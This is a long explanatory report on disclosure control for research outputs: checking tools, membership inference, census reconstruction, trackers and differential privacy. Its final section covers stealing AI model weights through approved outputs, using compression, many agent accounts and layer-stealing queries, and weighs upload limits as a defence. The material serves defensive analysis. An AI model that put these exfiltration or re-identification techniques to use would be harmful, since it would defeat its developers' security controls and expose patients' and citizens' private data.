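SACRO covers tables, histograms, survival curves and common regressions. It can hide cells that fail its checks, or the researcher can leave them in and write a request for an exception. The sample request in Preen and colleagues' paper reads "Trust me, I'm a professor!" SACRO records the reason but does not assess it. At the end of the session, it saves the results with a report, which a checker opens in a separate viewer.

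A person therefore still has to decide on exceptions, output types that SACRO does not support, and tables with negative or missing values. SACRO does not compare a table with other tables, partly because data holders often have no clear rules for doing so. A "pass" means only that the result has met the minimum checks that staff would otherwise make by hand.

Five British research environments, OpenSAFELY and four in Scotland, gave the developers feedback and tried installing SACRO on their own systems. The developers also wrote automatic tests that run more than 99% of the code. This work showed that SACRO runs and does what its designers intended, but it did not measure how many unsafe results SACRO catches or how many hours it saves. Even so, according to *Quantitative Data*, all the UK's secure facilities for social science and most of those for public health plan to use it. The shortage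 of checkers gives them a strong reason to do so.

### When the output is a trained model

Researchers also want to take out machine-learning models they have trained on the records. A model that predicts which patients will need intensive care is little use to a hospital while the model remains in a research environment. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that British environments had no mature way to check such models and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

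Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training records, which can leave traces of individuals in the model. A simple regression has so few parameters that each one reflects many people. A decision tree sorts people through a series of questions, and with common default settings it may keep splitting them until a branch holds only one person, like a table cell with a count of one. Some other types of model store the training records themselves. A large neural network has enough parameters to both learn general patterns and memorise details of particular records.

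Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model memorises in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on the hospital records of 228,508 patients, and attached a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Because the labels were random, the model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the model scored at most 0.549 for patients in its training data and about 0.5 for others. When the team deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it scored 1.

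Stibbe and colleagues also tried to extract diagnoses of depression by giving the model just enough of a patient's history to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data. At the best-performing checkpoint, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of the model's continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients outside the training data. They conclude that the large model weakly memorized its training patients as a group, and that none of their attacks reliably exposed an individual.

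### How to test a model before release

GRAIMatter, a British project on releasing trained models, found that a person cannot tell whether a model is safe by looking at it. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), which presents the project's conclusions, advises research environments to discuss the risk with researchers before a project starts, employ staff who understand machine learning, and attack each model themselves before releasing it. It also warns that a model may legally count as personal data, in which case data protection law would apply to whoever receives it.

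The usual test is a membership inference attack, in which a tester tries to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Many models are more confident about records they were trained on. The tester gives the model some records from the training data and some from outside it, and measures how well the model's confidence separates the two. So that the tester has outside records to use, GRAIMatter tells research environments to set aside some of the data and never give it to the research team.

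SACRO-ML, a companion to SACRO, automates much of this. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Before training, the tool warns researchers about risky settings, such as one that lets a decision tree narrow down to one person. After training, it attacks the model. In one attack, it removes a single fact from a person's record, tries every possible value and notes which one makes the model most confident. If this recovers the missing fact more often for people in the training data than for others, the model is leaking information about its training data.

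Smith and colleagues object to judging a model by its average leakage, since an average can hide a few badly exposed people. Similarly, a checker would not approve a table just because most of its cells were large enough. They also give one of their attacks more information than a real thief would have, to allow for better future attacks. But these attacks rely on the model's predictions, and someone who holds the weights can also examine the parameters directly.

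When an attack on a model fails, the model may be safe or the attack may have been weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in every thousand. If a tester runs it on 1,000 training records, one flag is likely even when nothing leaks, so a model that exposed one or two people could easily pass. Draft European guidelines from July 2026 require the risk to be insignificant for every individual. They call for testing but do not explain how to show that a test is good enough. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to try their own methods on models with known leaks first, and to state the smallest leak they can detect.

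Differential privacy, the noise-based guarantee that microdata.no's designers rejected, offers stronger evidence because it holds against any attack, including future ones. The noise makes a model less accurate, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

With the evidence this uncertain, research environments have adopted different policies. UK LLC, which provides access to data from long-running British population studies, lets researchers use AI methods but does not allow any model to leave. The University of Dundee's environment will consider a request to release one. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, staff assess both the researcher's understanding of the risks and the model itself, and they may refuse. In March, the Eastern England SDE (2026) published a procedure for researchers who want to export a model.

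*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a model more closely the more likely an attack is and the more harm a leak would do. Its 28 recommendations begin with the design of the project, because a researcher who learns only at the end that a model cannot leave has wasted the effort of training it.

An AI lab could forbid anyone to take out a checkpoint. But its researchers may train small models on the values inside a checkpoint and ask to take those models out, and the lab's checkers would then have to judge a file of parameters too.

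### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is the largest British example of a model trained inside a secure environment. It predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says that researchers trained it on more than 10 billion events from the records of about 57 million people, and that the model stays inside NHS England's secure data environment.

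NHS England paused the project in mid-2025, within weeks of announcing it. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reported that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that the training data included GP records collected for COVID-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. NHS England replied that approved researchers had done the work under a data sharing agreement, and that staff checked all results before release.

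The ICO's findings are hard to assess from outside. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account, says the complaint lapsed because the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data, rather than Health Data Research UK, the institute that arranged the researchers' access. According to medConfidential, a legal direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the GP records, but the project remains paused.

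The dispute was therefore about the project's purpose, not the safety of an output. In an August 2026 preprint quoted by medConfidential, the researchers say they had trained several versions of the model and measured their accuracy, but had not yet asked to export even those measurements. No checker has had to decide whether Foresight's weights could leave. medConfidential asks how the project could announce success when nobody had checked a result. Much of the press release described what the model might do, which requires no exported data, but NHS England goes further on its page, saying that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

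If anyone did ask to release the weights, the request would again raise the question of what the model may be used for. Inside the environment, NHS England can restrict the model to COVID-19 research. After release, NHS England could no longer enforce that limit or honour a patient's later objection.

The standard test would be less informative for Foresight than for most models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that membership is not secret when the training data cover a whole population. Almost everyone in England can assume that their records were included. But complete coverage also removes the doubt about identity that partly protected people in the Australian sample. Membership tests could still show how much the model had memorised if the researchers had kept some patients out of its training. The more important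 test would be whether someone who knew a few facts about a patient could get the model to supply the rest.

Critics of release would rather keep such models where they are. Luc Rocher, an Oxford privacy researcher quoted by ZME Science, says that building powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy is an unsolved scientific problem and that the models should remain under strict NHS control. medConfidential proposes testing a model inside the environment and releasing only what the researchers learn from it, such as which patients respond best to a drug. A checker can read and challenge such a finding. The finding would not help a hospital that wanted to run the model on its own patients, though the NHS could keep the model on its own computers and let hospitals send it questions. GRAIMatter recommends limiting these queries and having outsiders test the limits, because someone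 who asks enough questions may still extract facts about the people in the training data.

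## How can harmless outputs add up to a disclosure?

A checker who judges each result separately may approve two that are safe alone but not together. Suppose one table shows that 12 of the 40 patients in a study have diabetes. Another leaves out the only patient over 90 and shows 11 of 39. Both tables meet a minimum count of ten. But subtracting the second from the first shows that the omitted patient has diabetes, so anyone who knows that patient took part can learn the diagnosis. Statisticians call this differencing, and it is why US census centres make researchers declare every subsample.

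Rounding every figure to the nearest five turns both tables into 10 of 40, so the difference disappears, but this is partly luck. If the true counts had been 13 and 12, rounding would have produced 15 and 10. A reader who knows that the tables differ by one patient could then conclude that that patient has diabetes and that the exact counts were 13 and 12. Removing one case changes the rounded figure for one starting count in five (3, 8, 13, 18 and so on).

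Someone who can request many tables can repeat the comparison with different counts by adding the patients of another ward to both tables. If the man has diabetes and the counts are equally likely to end in any digit, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten such pairs will reveal it.

### Trackers

In 1972, the Canadian statistician Ivan Fellegi wrote about the danger of combining census tables. He and another statistician, Hansen, separately studied a defence in which the agency answers questions using only samples of its records. Subtracting one answer from another then becomes unreliable, because the target may not be in the sample. In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) objected that this defence suits only very large databases. They also showed that a minimum count gives little protection when users can choose their own groups.

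Denning and colleagues give the example of an invented college with 12 employees, whose computer rejects any question about fewer than two people. It also rejects questions about more than ten, since a user could otherwise ask about everyone except one person and subtract. An employee called Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so a user cannot ask for her salary directly. But the user can find out that the college's five women earn $90,000 in total, and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The researchers call the group of four women a tracker.

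That tracker works only against Dodd, but a general tracker works against anyone in the database. Any group will do if it has at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves at least twice the minimum outside it. Here the seven men qualify. The attack on Dodd's salary then has three steps:

1. Ask for the men's total ($104,000) and the women's total ($90,000). Together they make $194,000.
2. Ask for the total of "the men and any female computer science professor" ($119,000), and of "the women and any female computer science professor" ($90,000, because Dodd is already among the women).
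3. Add the two answers from step 2, which makes $209,000, and subtract $194,000. The remainder is $15,000.

The answers in step 2 count Dodd twice and every other employee once, so subtracting everyone once leaves only Dodd. An attacker can use the same method on any other person or group that the computer blocks questions about, and it takes at most six questions.

Raising the minimum does not help much. In a database of a million patients with a minimum count of ten, any group of between 20 and 999,980 people can serve as a general tracker. To rule out such groups, the agency would have to refuse every question about less than a quarter of the database. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

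### Regressions can be subtracted too

British checkers normally release regression coefficients unchanged, but coefficients can reveal an average that nobody asked to release. An ordinary regression with an intercept always predicts the average outcome when every explanatory variable is at its average. Most papers print the explanatory variables' averages, so anyone who also has the coefficients can calculate the average outcome.

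Suppose a researcher studies pay at a firm whose 101 employees have 14 years of schooling on average. Her regression predicts pay of £12,000 plus £1,500 for each year of schooling, so average pay is £33,000 and total pay is £3,333,000. She then reruns the regression without the director, who also has 14 years of schooling. The £12,000 falls to £10,200, so the other 100 employees earn £31,200 on average and £3,120,000 in total. The director earns the difference, £213,000.

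On a server that lets users define their own variables, a single regression can disclose a firm's data. If a variable is "yes" for only one firm, the regression reproduces that firm's value, but a checker may spot such a variable. An attacker can disguise it with an innocent-looking formula. If the target is the only firm with 1,203 employees, the attacker takes the gap between each firm's workforce and 1,203, adds 0.001, and divides 1 by the sum. The result is 1,000 for the target and less than 1 for every other firm.

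A point that far from the rest pulls the regression line almost exactly through itself. If the line for sales has an intercept of £4 million and a slope of £56,000, the target's sales are about £4 million plus 1,000 times £56,000, or £60 million. The output looks like an ordinary coefficient estimated from thousands of firms, so a checker would have to read the code to notice anything wrong.

### Averaging away the noise

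Adding random errors to results makes subtraction less reliable, unless the attacker can average the errors out. The original design of microdata.no shifts each count by up to five and uses the same shift every time a user repeats a question, so repetition doesn't help. But a user can calculate the same total in different ways. For example, the number of people with diabetes in a city is the count for men plus the count for women, and also the count for homeowners plus the count for everyone else. Each split has new errors, so the user can average the totals to get a better estimate.

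If every shift is an independent whole number between −5 and 5, all equally likely, adding two halves gives a total that is typically off by about 4.5. The average of 100 different splits is typically off by 0.45. With 400 splits, the error falls to 0.22, and rounding the average gives the true count about 97% of the time. Once the attacker has exact counts for the whole city and for the city without one resident, differencing works again. microdata.no has enough variables for hundreds of splits, but 400 requests about the same group would stand out in its logs.

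### How much noise is enough?

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large the errors in a database's answers must be to protect its data from an attacker who keeps asking questions. In their model, the database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The attacker can choose any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. The answer is off by at most E.

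They proved that an attacker can recover nearly all the bits if E grows more slowly than the square root of n. However small a fraction of wrong bits the attacker will accept, there is an attack that almost always stays within it once n is large enough. The number of questions and the computing time grow only polynomially with n, which computer scientists usually consider practical. To prevent this, a data holder needs errors of at least the order of √n, which is 100 for 10,000 patients and 1,000 for a million. These figures are only a rough guide to the minimum, because the theorem is about rates of growth.

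The reasoning is simplest for an attacker with unlimited time, who asks how many people are ill in every possible group and gets answers that are each off by at most E. The attacker then searches for any list, marking each person as ill or healthy, that fits every answer to within E. The search must succeed because the true list fits. None of the people whom the guessed list wrongly marks as ill are actually ill, so the database's answer for that group was at most E. The guessed list counts everyone in the group as ill, and its count is within E of the answer, so the group has at most 2E people. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people as healthy, so it is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to ten, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

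In the practical attack, the attacker asks about groups chosen at random, because nobody could ask about every group of 1,000 patients. The number of groups needed grows only slightly faster than n. The attacker then uses linear programming, a standard way of solving large sets of constraints, to find a list that fits the answers. Random groups work because a list with many mistakes will usually get the count for a random group wrong by something like √n, and smaller errors in the answers cannot hide that.

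Dinur and Nissim also showed that errors of about √T can be enough to protect the data against an attacker who can do only T steps of work. Limits on the number of questions, such as Statistics Canada's ten programs a day, therefore reduce the noise a system needs, as long as users cannot pool their answers.

### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The Census Bureau tested this kind of attack on its own publications. To protect the 2010 census, it had relied mainly on swapping, which meant exchanging some households' records with those of households elsewhere before making any tables. It still considered the swapped file too revealing to publish, so it released only a 10% sample of the records, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. But it also published tables made from the whole file for individual census blocks, some of which had a single resident.

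In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the file from those tables. They used 34 of the 180 published sets, covering sex, age, race and ethnicity by block and by tract, a larger area made up of blocks. For inhabited places, these 34 sets contain about 5 billion figures that cannot be derived from one another, or roughly 16 for each of the country's 309 million residents.

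Each figure is an equation. If a block has three women aged 55 to 59, then the numbers of white women, black women and so on of that age must add up to three. The team gave these equations to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which searched for a set of whole people that satisfied all of them. (Model weights are also unknowns that published results constrain, but the calculation for them is different.)

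One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Census tables show that 12 were black, four were white and none was Hispanic, and they give the number of people of each sex in each age group. Separate tables for each race show that the white residents were a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Only one set of 16 records fits all these tables. Anyone who knows that a man of 68 lives there can therefore work out the race and ethnicity in his census record, even though no table lists him.

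In other blocks, several sets of records might fit. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that there are practically infinitely many possible reconstructions, each assigning different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues, who had been studying this since 2019, calculated the maximum difference between any two solutions for the same block. With ages grouped into 38 bands, the maximum difference was zero for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the whole country, another solution could differ from theirs in at most 20.1% of records. This answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people, because an attacker can make the same calculation from public tables and see which blocks have only one solution.

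The calculation also measured how much extra tables reveal. With 32 tables, there was only one solution for the blocks where 82.9 million people lived. Adding two tables about race left only one solution for the blocks of another 14.3 million people.

The team then compared its reconstruction with the real census responses from before the swapping. Block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity all matched for 91.9% of the records. The share fell to 46.6% when exact age had to match, because most of the block tables give ages only in bands.

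To attach names, the team matched the reconstructed records by block, sex and age to a file of names, addresses and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. This gave 166 million possible identifications, of which 68 million (41%) were correct in every detail, including race and ethnicity. The commercial file was often out of date or wrong. When the team imitated a better-informed attacker by taking the identifying details from the census itself, it made 268 million links and got 209 million (78%) right.

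### Was it better than guessing?

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the early results of its reconstruction experiment "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a blog post about the dispute. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, replied that the Bureau had never checked how many matches it would get by chance. They found that the match rate for exact ages was higher in large blocks than in small ones. Random guessing would produce this pattern, because a large block is more likely to contain a person of any given description, whereas a real reconstruction should work best in small blocks.

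To measure the effect of chance, they filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, in line with the national population. They then drew random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the blocks 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right in 77.8% of cases, so the expected match rate on age, sex, race and ethnicity together is 40.9%. The version of the Bureau's reconstruction they examined had a match rate of 46.48%.

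Ruggles and Van Riper acknowledged that chance explained less in the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau matched just over 20% of records on all four facts, while random guessing got age and sex alone right only 2.6% of the time. But they pointed out that the Bureau was still wrong about almost 80% of the people in these blocks, and they doubted that anyone would go to such trouble to learn facts as mundane as age and race.

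Abowd and colleagues replied by comparing the attack with two ways of guessing. One assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and the other assigns them in proportion to the block's mix. They also looked separately at people who lived in blocks with only one solution, differed from the majority of their neighbours, and were the only person of their sex and age band in the block. The figures below are for the better-informed attacker.

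| Method | Correct among all links | Correct among links to people unlike their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Commonest answer in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The left-hand column supports Ruggles and Van Riper. Most Americans live among people of their own race and ethnicity, so a guess is usually right, and the overall rate is weak evidence of whether the tables leaked anything. Guessing the most common answer even beat the reconstruction when the team used the commercial file. But for people unlike their neighbours, the tables revealed something that guessing could not. Of about 3.4 million such people, the attack linked 2.4 million and correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.3 million. With the commercial file, it was still correct for 560,000, or 95% of those it linked.

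This is the better test because it counts only what an attacker could not have learned if a particular person's answers had been left out of the tables. Working out that someone in a 97% white county is probably white does not breach anyone's confidence, since the guess would be just as good if that person had never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues say that they chose race and ethnicity, which may seem mundane, as an illustration. The same approach might reveal that a couple is same-sex, that a child is adopted or that more people live in a flat than the lease allows.

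### Keeping a record of what has gone out

Ordinary access controls cannot prevent these attacks, since every question comes from someone entitled to ask it. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) points out that such controls keep no history of the information already given out. A checker, whether a person or software, needs that history to stop differencing.

A data holder that keeps a record of past releases can refuse a table whose sample is too close to an earlier one's. A rule that any two samples must be identical or differ by at least ten people would have blocked both the diabetes tables and the attacks on Dodd. It would not stop someone from combining three tables. Suppose a clinic has 41 patients and releases results for all of them, for the 18 men and for the 22 women under 90. Any two of these groups differ by at least 19 people, but subtracting the results for the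 men and the younger women from the total leaves the results of one woman aged 90 or older.

Software can search for such combinations by treating each count or total as an equation and testing whether any sum of equations isolates one person. Medians, graphs and regressions are harder to write as equations. The search also covers only the releases the data holder knows about, and another agency may hold records on the same people.

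A simpler precaution is to limit the groups that researchers can define. If everyone must use the same age bands and the oldest band is "80 and over", nobody can request a table of patients under 90. This suits official statistics better than research, where a study may depend on an unusual group.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what all releases together can reveal, without anyone having to predict how an attacker will combine them. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that it addresses the risk that the statistics themselves can reveal information about a person, even when an organisation fully controls who gets the data, where they go and what people use them for.

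The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Including one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so whatever an attacker sees would have been almost as likely if the person had stayed out of the study. This limit holds no matter what else the attacker knows.

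*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, the journal version of a 2006 paper) showed how to achieve differential privacy by adding noise. The amount depends on the statistic's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change it. One person can change a count by only 1, so the standard method adds an error with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, the average error is ten. This would hide the difference between 12 and 11 diabetic patients, but the published figure might easily be 3 or 25. An error of ten hardly matters for a count of 12,000.

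Each release weakens the protection, and the losses add up. If one release multiplies a probability by at most e^0.1, two multiply it by at most e^0.2. A hundred releases with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 10, which statisticians call the privacy budget used. The probability could then be multiplied by as much as e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee offers little protection. To keep the total at 1, the data holder would have to cut ε to 0.01 for each release, which would raise the average error in a count from 10 to 100.

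The total is an upper limit on the true loss. The losses from counts of separate age groups, for example, do not add up, because each person belongs to only one group. But unlike a record of past tables, the budget covers differencing, trackers, averaging and attacks nobody has invented yet.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 records and repeated their attack. Among the people it linked who were unlike their neighbours, the attack was right about only 21.8%, little better than guessing in proportion to the block's mix. Swapping protected these people much less well, and the attack was still right about 77.9% of them after the team had swapped half of all households.

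The Bureau may not use this method in 2030. Under the Department of Commerce's June 2026 order, it must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, and suppress figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban on noise also covers swapping and synthetic data. The Bureau says that coarsening and suppression can reduce what it publishes about small areas and groups. It plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reported that many data experts think the order makes it harder, if not impossible, to publish useful local data and keep people's answers confidential.

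Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that attacks become trivial without noise, because an attacker knows that every figure is exact and can solve the equations the figures form. This is slightly overstated, because the order banning noise still allows rounding. But rounding follows a fixed rule, and an attacker can work around it by comparing enough tables.

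### Why most research environments do without it

Most trusted research environments do not use differential privacy, partly because their researchers study small groups. Noise that shifted a count by ten would ruin a study of a rare cancer with 30 cases. Even the designers of microdata.no, whose users study whole populations, rejected differential privacy.

The budget is also awkward to manage, because all studies of the same patients share it. If OpenSAFELY's first 200 projects had split a total ε of 10 equally, each would have had 0.05, enough to release one count with an average error of 20. Once the projects had used up the budget, the data holder would have to stop releasing results about those patients or accept a weaker guarantee. Somebody would also have to decide which studies deserved the most accurate answers.

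The right amount of noise is also hard to set for ordinary research code, because it depends on how far one person could change each result. That limit is easy to find for a count, but one person could change an average income by any amount unless the program first caps extreme incomes, as microdata.no does. A script in R or Stata may calculate dozens of statistics, each of which needs its own limit and its own noise. A data holder could supply ready-made functions that handle this, as Statistics Canada does for its rounded tables, but researchers would lose the freedom to write their own methods.

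## Could approved research outputs be used to rebuild model weights?

A patient's diagnosis can be a single bit of information (ill or not ill), so no limit on the volume of released results can protect it. Such a limit can help protect model weights because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. To smuggle it out as research results, a thief would have to get about a terabyte of results approved.

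Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, each of whom may release 1 megabyte a day. Together they can release a gigabyte a day, so releasing a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days even if they released nothing else. If each may release only 10 kilobytes a day, it would take about 274 years.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that weights might be much easier to secure than most secret files because they are much bigger. A limit on upload volume also works even if nobody knows how a thief hides the data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. According to Rinberg, Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason.

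Such limits are harder to set for a commercial chatbot, because customers need its answers. The blog post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* cites an estimate that a data centre's total output over a model's lifetime could be within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size. Research results can be far smaller. The US Census Bureau allows regression coefficients four significant digits, and a number that short can carry only about 13 bits, ignoring its sign and decimal point. A table of 100 such numbers therefore holds about 160 bytes, and a researcher allowed 10 kilobytes a day could release about 60 of these tables.

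A graph saved as a 1.5-megabyte image could hide as much data as 9,000 of those tables. An AI lab could remove most of the space for hiding weights by releasing only the numbers behind a graph, as OpenSAFELY encourages.

The output limits that health and social researchers work under today would be too loose to protect model weights. If 1,000 projects each downloaded JoSuA's maximum of 64 megabytes a month, they would take out a terabyte in about 16 months. If 1,000 researchers each released one file a day of the largest size OpenSAFELY accepts, they would reach a terabyte in about two months.

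### Compression, extra accounts and partial copies

A thief can steal a model without taking every bit of the original file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far someone could shrink a model before smuggling it out. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress a model further because they can repair the damage later with extra training.

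They compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data its developers had used. The compressed model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. A model that started with random weights and received the same training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the compressed weights preserved nearly all the ability the test measures.

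Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, counting from weights stored at 16 bits each. From one byte each, it is about sevenfold. They also project that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. They based that projection on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not test whether the model still worked. The table applies both figures to the lab with 1,000 researchers.

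| Each researcher's daily limit | One byte per parameter (1 TB) | 1.15 bits per parameter (144 GB) | 0.1 bits per parameter (12.5 GB, projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 2.7 years | 144 days | 12.5 days |
| 10 kB | 274 years | 39 years | 3.4 years |

The 1-megabyte limit no longer looks safe, but the 10-kilobyte limit would still delay a thief for years. Large models may not compress as well as the small one did. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to 1.52 bits each, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they gave it only a twentieth of the repair training. They also trained a model to make its weights harder to compress, but this made compression only 3–10% harder.

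Extra accounts let a thief extract weights faster if each account has its own output allowance. Brown and colleagues modelled a theft from a chatbot with 100 million daily users, in which the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and hides weights in a tenth of the data those accounts receive. On those figures, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model through text would take about 16 years. If each account also received one image a day, it would take four months, or four days if the weights were compressed 32-fold.

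A research lab knows its staff, but AI agents now do research too, and a lab could easily have more of them than people. The calculation for 1,000 researchers already assumes that the thief controls every account. On the same assumption, if 100,000 agents could each export a megabyte a day, the thief could take a terabyte of uncompressed weights in ten days. The lab therefore needs to limit everyone's combined exports, even though one researcher's large file might then delay a colleague's.

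Some legitimate results would also be too large to release. Interpretability researchers study activations, the values a model computes at each layer while it processes text. A model with 100 layers of 10,000 values each produces a million values for every token, or 2 megabytes at two bytes per value. The activations for 750 words of text (about 1,000 tokens) would fill about 2 gigabytes, twice what all 1,000 researchers could release in a day under the looser limit. Researchers would have to analyse activations inside the system and take out only summaries.

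Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That is reasonable for a thief who starts with nothing, but some thieves will already have a related model. Suppose a lab has fine-tuned a model whose original weights are public. One common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in an adapter, made up of pairs of much smaller matrices. For a layer with 100 million weights (10,000 by 10,000), an adapter of rank 16, the size that Rinberg and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments, needs only 320,000 numbers. At that ratio and one byte per number, the changes to a trillion-parameter model would fit in about 3 gigabytes.

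The calculation also covers only what the lab counts, and error messages, program logs and researchers' code can all carry data. In a forum discussion titled *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, one participant recommends aggressively reducing the size and variety of logs in a secure system. OpenSAFELY's 10-kilobyte limit on the part of a log that researchers can see would help, but someone who ran 1,000 jobs a day could still read 10 megabytes of logs.

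### What ordinary results reveal about weights

Results from a model give some information about its weights, much as census tables do about the records behind them, but most results give very little. A score on a test with 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible values, so it contains at most 10 bits of information. A graph of that score at 1,000 checkpoints contains at most 1,250 bytes.

Simple models are easy to reconstruct from their outputs. Brown and colleagues recount that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier using only its public query service. A logistic classifier estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It has one weight for each input plus a constant, and each exact probability it returns gives one equation relating these unknowns. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to recover them.

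Some kinds of output reveal more about a model's weights than others. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied gradients in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Companies can offer gradients to customers to explain a decision, and interpretability researchers use them routinely. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one request reveals them all.

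Milli and colleagues also analyzed a small neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the weights, an attacker needs on the order of h log h gradients to recover a network that behaves identically. With ordinary predictions, the attacker needs at least on the order of d × h. For 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is hundreds of gradients compared with about 100,000 predictions.

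*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that in experiments on a small image classifier, ten gradients were as useful to an attacker as 1,000 predictions. But a gradient contains a number for every input, and each image had 784 pixels, so the ten gradients contained at least 7,840 numbers. The attacker therefore needed fewer requests, but not less data. A limit on the number of requests would not account for the size of the gradients, but a limit on bytes would.

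The best-known attack on a commercial language model, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), recovered one layer. The last layer of these models converts a few thousand hidden values into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary independently in only as many ways as there are hidden values. Someone who collects enough scores can work out how many hidden values there are and recover the layer itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

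The team used only the access OpenAI sold to any customer. For under $20, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, which have 1,024 and 2,048 hidden values. They also found the number of hidden values in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission, and the team deleted what they had taken. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

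One layer is a small part of a model. In the open LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the last layer holds about 2% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter model. They explain that earlier methods for recovering whole networks do not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger, include components those methods cannot handle, and return numbers of limited precision.

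Later research has not closed that gap. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that the major models no longer accept the queries used in the 2024 attack. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a shift from imitating models to inferring their structure and parameters, but the November survey *From Models to Services* (2026) still uses the 2024 attack as its example of recovering a production language model's parameters.

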